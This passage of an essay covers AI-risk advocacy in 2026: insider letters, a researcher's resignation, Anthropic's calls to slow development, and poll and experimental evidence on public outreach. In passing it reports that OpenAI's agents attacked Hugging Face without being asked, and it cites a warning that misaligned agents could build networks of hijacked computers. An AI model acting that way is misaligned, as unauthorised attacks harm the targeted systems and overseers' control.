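Even employees who are free to criticise their company generally cannot describe unreleased models or internal decisions. Some of this secrecy is meant to improve safety. Anthropic, for example, mostly withholds research on making models more capable because publishing it could speed up the field. But secrecy also prevents insiders from publishing the evidence that would make their conclusions convincing. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter painfully short of specifics. METR, which is outside the companies,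 sees less of their work but can show readers its data.

Employees who hold equity have a reason to stay quiet about risk, because a warning that leads governments to restrict their company's products will probably lower the value of its shares. Sceptics suspect that equity instead encourages warnings. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them over smaller competitors. The accusation is more plausible for a claim that AI will soon be extremely powerful than for a request that companies stop building it.

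### Loyalty and influence inside the company

Loyalty and the fear of losing influence are harder to document because they involve no signed agreement. A researcher who thinks her employer is more careful than its competitors may worry that criticising it will help a worse company win. In an online argument in 2026, a defender of Anthropic told MIRI's Rob Bensinger that any support for MIRI would go towards "knifing other safety advocates" while Sam Altman built AGI regardless. Bensinger replied that he had heard this before, when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days. People said then, he recalled, that it was crucial to back Altman and Elon Musk because Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could not be trusted.

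A researcher who criticises her company in public may also find that colleagues stop consulting her. When Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, joined the public discussion in September 2026, he wondered whether his post would "get me into (more) trouble". Zeteo mocked the remark as trivial beside human extinction. But if speaking out does bring trouble, a researcher who has useful influence over how a company trains its models could lose it.

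### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that progress. They wanted the ability to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown now.

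The 2024 letter asked employers for more freedom. Many company leaders signed the newer letter themselves. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders as signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. OpenAI said in its own statement that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

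Some employees went much further than these statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people would survive only by agreeing to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed a stop and hoped for many coexisting superintelligences. A signature shows that someone wants the option of slowing down, but it is little evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

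By a rough count on the first evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people in sales and administration, so the shares among researchers were probably higher. A copy of the list saved the same day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed the letter. This suggests that a chief executive's support does not remove every worry about speaking, though some signatories may just dislike publicity.

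Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was still too soft. He pointed out that an ordinary reader could take "emerging risks" to mean recent hacking incidents, while a signatory could take it to mean the replacement of humanity. The blogger thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was the right decision because it let more people sign.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

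Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable and was not an alignment researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September 2026, US time, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but felt locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

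In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that competitive pressure would eventually lead it to cut corners. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company's shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI. After four months at the company, he also had less internal influence to lose than the head of a team would.

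Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and had much more to lose, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he added that current models do not threaten extinction. Coxon told CNN the same.

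Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team at Anthropic, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

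These posts were not company statements, but they differ in how much they reveal about Anthropic. Hubinger's 10 percent is his own estimate, which another employee could reject. His statement that Anthropic lacks a plan reveals more, because it describes the company and he is one of the people who would have to write the plan. Marks's remark about senior staff is one insider's impression, and he published no survey to support it. Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than the coverage implied. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance that losing control of AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, though that question had no ten-year deadline.

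Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked for comment. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic had recently described steps to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. That description concerns the company's conduct and does not mention Hubinger's estimate or his admission.

Zeteo collected statements by Coxon and eight others and asked why they had taken so long to speak out. One likely reason is that agreeing with a colleague is safer than speaking first. Many may also have thought they were already helping by doing research.

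### Amodei's call to slow down

Within days, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

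He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. In the meantime, he wanted to keep restrictions on chip exports to China so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

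Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want companies to stop training models. His view is close to the intermediate scenario of 2023, in which enough research can prevent a catastrophe. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, and MIRI wants a halt with no fixed end.

The essay appeared on Amodei's personal website, but it committed Anthropic to the first step, which OpenAI promised to match. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right." Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American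 dominance.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. In an early December critique, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei presented his five main elements as a minimum and opposed a broad federal law that would override state rules. Anthropic's chief executive thus followed the September warnings with a more detailed legislative proposal, though in July he had already begun asking for tools to slow AI.

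### Whether companies say less than their staff believe

Coxon's remark about careful phrasing repeated a complaint from earlier in 2026, when Bensinger accused Anthropic and Amodei of an "egregious candor gap". Bensinger was writing in a personal capacity, though he works on MIRI's communications and competes with Anthropic for the public's attention.

Bensinger accepted that Amodei had made alarming statements, such as giving a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". But Amodei gave that number on stage when asked, and few people outside the field would know what it meant. Bensinger thought a company should be judged by the average of its statements, weighted by how visible it tries to make each one. A frightening paragraph in a long essay would count for much less than a cheerful product announcement. This test is reasonable, but Bensinger did not calculate the average,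 and he chose the examples himself.

In one of his better examples, Bensinger quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", and that it might be best to approach them by dealing with more immediate risks first. Bensinger objected that Amodei should not call the risks of powerful AI distant when he expects it within years. Anthropic did address the subject in December 2023, when its co-founder Jared Kaplan submitted a statement to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) began much as the *Core views* had, by comparing AI's possible impact with that of the industrial and scientific revolutions.

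Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented Amodei's 38-page January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a warning of civilisation-level damage. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, thought the essay also strongly implied that Anthropic had the technical problem under control if it could keep a small lead. In a passage Bensinger quotes, Greenblatt disagreed with this and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did too. Hubinger's September post confirmed that at least one senior staff member disagreed.

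A defender of Anthropic replied to Bensinger that the company doesn't say every strategy except a pause is hopeless, since it doesn't believe that. Bensinger answered that he had never asked the company to say so. A company can think it has a good chance of solving alignment and still say plainly that failure could kill everyone. The defender is right that disagreeing with MIRI isn't evidence of concealment. It is better evidence if a company's message differs from what its own researchers believe. The September posts provide some evidence of such a difference, although the few people who posted may be more worried than their colleagues.

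Bensinger later apologised for parts of the original criticism. He had mixed Amodei's present views with general tendencies among funders and had summarised opponents' opinions in words they would reject. But he maintained his charge against Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei defended the company in general terms, writing that it has always put substantial effort into informing the public about risks, even when people accused it of hype or "doomerism".

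### The case for staying

Anthropic's main argument for doing safety research inside a leading company is that some of it cannot be done elsewhere. It wrote in *Core views* that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If those models turn out to be dangerous, proving it also requires access to them. A company's own team can also help build a good method into the next model.

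The argument applies much better to alignment researchers than to people with Coxon's job. Anthropic would lose safety research if Hubinger resigned, whereas it lost someone who made its models stronger when Coxon did. Hubinger and Marks showed that a researcher can warn the public without resigning first, although less senior people may find this riskier.

Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful models will help researchers make later models safe. If that works, the researchers who direct those models could matter more than almost any campaigner. But the plan also gives the companies a safety reason to build more powerful models, and they already have a commercial one. In June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale that could value it at nearly $2 trillion.

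Amodei argues that a careful company also improves its competitors. In his November essay, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He wrote that after a few people did this, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Most of this is hard for outsiders to check. thezvi worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly because they thought Anthropic wanted to hear it.

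His larger objection was that Anthropic's success encourages competitors to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, the benefit of copying them does not make up for the faster development. He also noted that Amodei has admitted a company can influence safety standards from second place. That weakens the argument that Anthropic has to stay in the lead, but a company in second place would still need an alignment team.

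## What outreach achieves, and how it can backfire

People who warn the public about AI have more trouble finding out what they achieved than a researcher at an AI company, who can at least check whether her employer used her method in its next model. For a warning to change policy, people have to come across it, believe it, and care enough for politicians to notice, and the politicians then have to pass a law or put pressure on companies. Campaigners can count their audience fairly easily from book sales and website views, but so many other people and events influence a law that nobody can say with much confidence what one book or briefing contributed.

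### How many people outreach reaches

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. In late 2025, MIRI told prospective donors that the book had also made Audible's best-of-the-year list and The New Yorker's list of the best books of the year so far. Interviews with the authors had millions of views. Some journalists called the book a must-read, while others dismissed it.

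A place on a bestseller list shows that a book sold well compared with its competitors that week, but not how many buyers finished it or agreed with it beforehand. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, though it saw promising signs. Mainstream journalists had begun to mention the possibility of rogue superintelligence routinely, and MIRI's staff found that friends and strangers took the issue more seriously. Anyone could check the change in news coverage by counting articles, but AI companies' announcements might also explain an increase.

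Video makers have better data, since YouTube records how long people watch. In 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch compared the cost-effectiveness of channels about AI safety. *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos*, a response to their work, explains that they multiplied viewing time by three ratings: the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message, and its alignment with what they wanted people to hear. Their measure was roughly

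score = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ dollars spent

Unlike the minutes, the ratings are judgements, so if two people differ by a factor of two on each of the three, their scores for the same channel can differ by a factor of eight. Spending affects the ranking just as much. Rational Animations, an animation channel, ranked low mainly because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

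Mox, which was recruiting video makers for a paid fellowship, estimated that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing on average. That is very cheap, but those minutes should not be treated as changed minds, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a video lasts 12 minutes, so a dollar buys ten complete viewings, and four in ten viewers come away more aware of the danger, which is about what one early experiment found. If each of those viewers counted as a changed mind, a dollar would change four. The $63 million that one pro-regulation group spent on the 2026 midterms would then change about 250 million, nearly the number of adults in the United States.

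Much of the time spent watching AI safety videos comes from the same enthusiasts watching one after another, and people who choose to watch a film about AI risk are often already worried. Spending another million dollars would also probably buy less attention than the last million did, because the keenest viewers come first. *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* argues, more fundamentally, that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A video that persuades fifty people to change careers could be worth more than one that a million people half-watch.

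### Whether people believe the warning

Experimenters can learn more than video makers about how a message affects people, because they choose who sees it and can question them before and after. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, began running such experiments before most of the current interest in AI. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* summarises the organisation's first study, in which 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50, each read an article or watched a video. Both before and afterwards, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

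On average, 40 percent of participants either ranked AI higher the second time or named it when they had not before. This figure ranged from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos did better than articles.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven recent media items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item. *AI X-Risk in the News* reports the results, including those for Yudkowsky's TIME article from the previous month. The table gives the clearest comparisons.

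| Item | Participants who became more aware | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's TIME article raised readers' estimates of the danger more than any other item. Another TIME article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised them by only about 4 points, so the magazine's name can't fully explain the effect. The Observatory thought trust in the outlet mattered, since over 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two Fox News items.

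With 50 people per item, though, the gap between 48 and 52 percent is two people. Even the difference between 48 and 30 percent falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The outlets also ran different stories with different speakers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trust. A reader of the first study also pointed out that people on Prolific, where the Observatory found its participants, are unusually liberal and educated. Fox News might do better with its own viewers.

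The larger weakness is that neither study had a comparison group. Participants answered a question about extinction, read something alarming, and answered the same question a few minutes later. Most people can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. Other researchers have used a quick shift of this kind to check their methods. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a survey experiment on human-like descriptions of AI. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet of articles to test whether one reading session could produce a detectable change.

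Nobody yet knows how long the change lasts. The Observatory did not follow up with its participants, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied here, the average rise of 6.8 points in the first study would shrink to about 3.4.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke about the book to an audience of about 180 at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

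Survey respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it. On average, respondents also became somewhat more confident in their answers. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

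The Harvard audience was unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and before Soares had said anything, their estimate was already ten times the median of 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023 when asked a very similar question. Soares, whose persuasiveness the study tested, was also one of its authors, as he and Kestin make plain.

The breakdown by prior knowledge is more interesting than the average.

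| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups started with similar estimates and ended with different ones. Perhaps the better-informed had already heard the arguments and adjusted their views years ago. Or perhaps they found Kestin's counterarguments more convincing than newcomers did, such as his suggestion that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The evidence that experts became less worried is very weak, since only two lowered their estimates. There is much better evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade, which supports MIRI's decision to write mainly for them.

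### Whether belief makes people act

People can accept that AI might kill them and still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, therefore asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. They had to choose because people who are asked for ratings tend to call everything important.

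Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test was not designed to distinguish between them. A simpler possibility is that people found the other messages more believable.

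The Observatory's results and these are compatible. A message about extinction can raise someone's estimate of the danger while she remains more interested in her job. The ranking method can't show that extinction messages fail, because one theme has to come last even if all six work well. Nobody in the test signed a petition, either. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to talk about everyday harms, so an independent repeat would be useful.

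Participants in their own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely thought of politics as the answer. They often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A campaigner who switches from warning about extinction to warning about job losses might therefore hold people's attention but still prompt few letters to Congress.

### What the polls have recorded since 2022

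Polls can show whether national opinion has moved, though not which message moved it, while experiments show what a message can do in ideal conditions. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* brings together surveys in which Americans listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without being prompted to think about AI.

| Survey | Share who named AI |
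|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% |

The Observatory calls this a rough measure because some participants plainly don't take the questions seriously, and it doesn't think the 34 percent means much by itself. The trend is more informative, since a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about five points, which is too small to explain a fivefold rise.

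Timing gives some idea of the causes. The share rose by nine points in the 20 months between two surveys, and the book came out in September 2025, about three months before the second. The share then rose another ten points in less than a year. The Observatory attributed the recent rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems. The book may have helped people interpret that news, but no one surveyed the public just before and just after publication, so the series can't isolate its effect.

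A larger poll shows no change over roughly the same period. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62 percent of voters in October 2026 thought AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humankind. The share was about the same in August 2025, before the book, the attack on Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon's resignation. The later poll included more than 3,500 registered voters, so a large shift would probably have shown up.

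The results probably differ because the questions do. The Reuters poll measures whether people agree when someone suggests the danger, as most already did in 2025, while the Observatory measures whether they think of it unaided. If both are right, the past year made an existing worry come to mind more easily but didn't persuade many more people to share it. That would still be an achievement for campaigners, because politicians respond to what voters bring up.

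AI is still a lower priority for voters than the economy. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy, at 84 percent. In another October poll, described in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten wanted the next Congress to make AI laws a high priority, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living.

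It is also unclear how much of that interest concerns losing control of AI. The Reuters poll found that 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Data centres may be the most immediate political issue. According to Pew Research Center, 61 percent of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, and 8 percent like such leaders. A politician could reasonably respond to these polls by opposing a data centre without mentioning superintelligence.

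Voters rank AI eleventh among issues, which limits what outreach to the general public can achieve for now. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters rank an issue low, public opinion has much less influence on policy, and officials and organised interests mostly decide. While AI ranks this low, a campaigner may get further by speaking to officials directly.

### What lawmakers say in private, sign and vote for

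The London campaign group ControlAI briefs politicians systematically and, by its own count, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 had put their names to its campaign, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

The number of supporters is far more useful than the number of video views, because each supporter is named and anyone can check the count. The supporters are still a small part of Parliament, whose two houses have more than 1,400 members. Some may also have agreed with ControlAI before they met its staff. To learn how many people a briefing persuades, ControlAI would have to choose at random which of the willing lawmakers to brief first, then compare their public positions with those of the lawmakers still waiting. This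 would be feasible with a few hundred lawmakers.

A politician risks little by signing. The British government had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules, so a member of the governing party could sign believing she was only asking it to keep its promise. The government had still not introduced a bill when the number of supporters passed 100.

MIRI's evidence from Washington is further removed from action. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and it found its meetings with policymakers more productive than a year earlier. It did not name the members, and their praise may have been politeness. MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. Invitations are somewhat better evidence, since they are public and take official time. In late 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Malo Bourgon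 to testify, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board heard from the MIRI researcher Aaron Scher about how to verify limits on AI.

Lawmakers who privately sympathise with warnings about AI often don't act on them. A lawmaker may believe the warnings but think her constituents don't, or she may fear the money that AI companies can spend against her. Even if she endorses a campaign, she can still vote against a particular bill because of its cost or wording. And a bill that passes can still be vetoed, as California's SB 1047 was.

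Federal law had changed little by October 2026. Reuters reported that Congress had failed to agree on AI legislation and that lawmakers would probably be away until after the midterms. Instead, President Trump had announced voluntary principles, which six companies accepted. These included working with independent auditors but specified no consequences for a company that broke them.

Even this modest result has too many possible causes to be credited to any campaign. In the preceding three months, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed a letter, Coxon had resigned, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a slowdown. Amodei attributed his change of mind to what AI systems had begun to do. Campaigners can fairly say they had spent years preparing people to understand such events, but it is hard to think of a measurement that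 would prove them right or wrong.

### Attracting new competitors

Some critics think warnings about AI have already made the danger worse, by convincing ambitious people that AI would be enormously powerful and that they should be the ones to build it.

People who argue that outreach can backfire usually cite OpenAI. In 2014 Elon Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early the next year Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email that he doubted anyone could stop AI development, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI with several others that December.

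MIRI's outreach may have sped up AGI development. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference MIRI co-organised. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

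Altman is a good witness to why he started OpenAI, but he was also teasing his best-known critic, and he could not know what would have happened otherwise. Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Somebody would surely have built large language models without OpenAI. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off the commercial race, which might otherwise have started a year or several years later. Someone who thinks alignment researchers badly need time would consider several years a serious loss.

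Current campaigns are less likely to draw new competitors into AI. In 2014 few investors thought about superintelligence, so a warning could bring it to their attention. By 2025 every large technology company had an AI programme, and there was hardly anyone left to alert. The message has also changed. Saying that AI will be immensely powerful and must be in good hands invites listeners to build it themselves. The claim that AI will kill everyone no matter who builds it gives listeners who believe it no reason to compete.

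Outreach may backfire if a government accepts that AI will be powerful but not that people could lose control of it, because that government then has a strong reason to build AI faster. According to Reuters, Trump usually answers calls for limits by saying that American companies would fall behind China's. He didn't need alignment researchers to tell him that AI matters, and no one has shown that a warning made any government speed up. Still, a race between states would be much harder to stop than one more start-up, so even a small chance of provoking one could outweigh much successful persuasion.

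### Party politics and the word "doomer"

Climate change shows what can happen when a scientific warning becomes associated with one party. In a Pew Research Center poll, 66 percent of people planning to vote for Democrats called environmental and climate policy very important, compared with 15 percent of those backing Republicans. If AI risk became similarly partisan, advocates would find it much harder to get laws that survive a change of government. A treaty would be harder still, since the US Senate must approve one by a two-thirds majority.

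AI has begun to divide the parties. It was very important to 54 percent of Democratic voters and 34 percent of Republican voters, a gap of 20 points, compared with 51 points for the environment. In an Associated Press and NORC poll covered in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI is developing too fast.

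The parties are closer on what to do about AI. In the Reuters poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, and a third of Republicans said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all. Few people in the Associated Press poll thought either party was better at handling AI. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who disagree on most issues, have both called for federal action.

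Outreach can't be blamed for the whole gap. Voters often take their position on a new issue from their party's leaders, and a Republican president has spoken against slowing down. Data centres, jobs and distrust of rich technologists could also divide people, even if alignment organisations did no outreach. The polls mostly describe a single moment, so they can't show whether the gap widened after a particular campaign.

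Opponents of regulation call people who expect a catastrophe "doomers". The word suggests that the fear is a matter of temperament, and it lets the speaker avoid answering the argument. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said in 2025 that the "doomers" had been wrong in their predictions. He later accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

No one seems to have tested how the label affects listeners. It evidently didn't stop 62 percent of voters from thinking that AI could threaten humanity's future. It may work better on officials and journalists, who have more reason to fear looking foolish in front of colleagues. It would probably also become more effective if campaigners named a date for disaster and the date passed without one.

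Organisations can reduce the partisan risk by choosing their speakers and outlets carefully. The Observatory's results suggest that people respond better to outlets they trust, which for many Republicans would not include CNN. In the message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. But an organisation that funds candidates will find it hard to look neutral, even if it gives to both parties.

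### Distraction from present harms

When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, some of the strongest objections came from people who also wanted tighter control of AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose earlier work the letter cited, replied that it ignored existing harms such as worker exploitation, discrimination, and the concentration of power in a few companies. That June, Nature argued in an editorial that talk of a future doomsday distracted from present risks.

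The argument assumes that attention is limited, so that worry about one danger displaces worry about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned participants more throughout.

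This experiment is the best on any of the ways outreach might backfire. It is far larger than the Observatory's studies, and it compares people who saw different headlines. The researchers also had no obvious wish to help campaigners. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes announced the result with the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against campaigners.

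Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A person can easily worry about both, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Critics such as Gebru mainly objected to how journalists, funders and governments divide their attention, and a survey of the public can't settle whether they were right. Researchers could test this by counting, for example, how often lawmakers raised discrimination by AI systems before and after the letter.

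By 2026 there was more reason to expect the reverse problem. Jobs and data centres dominated the politics of AI, and groups concerned about extinction had started to write about both. MIRI hopes that readers who come for news about employment will go on to read about superintelligence. Its writing on employment could instead help produce laws that protect workers and neighbourhoods but do not restrict the training of dangerous systems.

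### Scientists who become advocates

Scientists are persuasive partly because listeners think they have no agenda. Once scientists demand a policy, a sceptic can say they chose their evidence to support it. Alignment organisations depend on this trust more than most campaigners do, because ordinary voters can't check claims about the goals of systems that don't exist yet.

John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether advocacy damages a climate scientist's credibility in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). More than 1,200 Americans each read one of six Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist. In some he only reported a finding, and in others he urged people to act or favoured a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six. His credibility fell only when he argued for building more nuclear power stations, and even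 then readers did not lose trust in climate scientists in general. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with alignment researchers.

Endorsing a candidate seems to be riskier. After Nature endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some of 4,260 participants about the endorsement and compared them with the rest. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and were less willing to get information about Covid from it. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal.

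The two experiments suggest that a researcher can safely say the danger is real and somebody should act, but that she takes more risk if she demands an unpopular remedy, and the most if she endorses a party. A halt to advanced AI might be less unpopular than nuclear power was with Kotcher's readers. Quinnipiac University found that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent preferred that companies slow down.

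Machine learning researchers may be less forgiving of exaggeration than the public. A researcher who thinks MIRI exaggerates can stop reading its technical papers or advise a student not to work there, and opinion polls would not detect this. MIRI has less to lose now that it does little alignment research, but the risk is much greater for METR and Redwood Research, which need engineers at AI companies to take their results seriously.

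AI company executives start with less public trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them. When an executive warns that AI is dangerous, people can believe the warning because it goes against the executive's interests, or dismiss it as advertising. Independent researchers have no product to sell, so their credibility is more valuable to the field and worth protecting when they decide what to ask for.

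## Whether to state the full view or a moderate one

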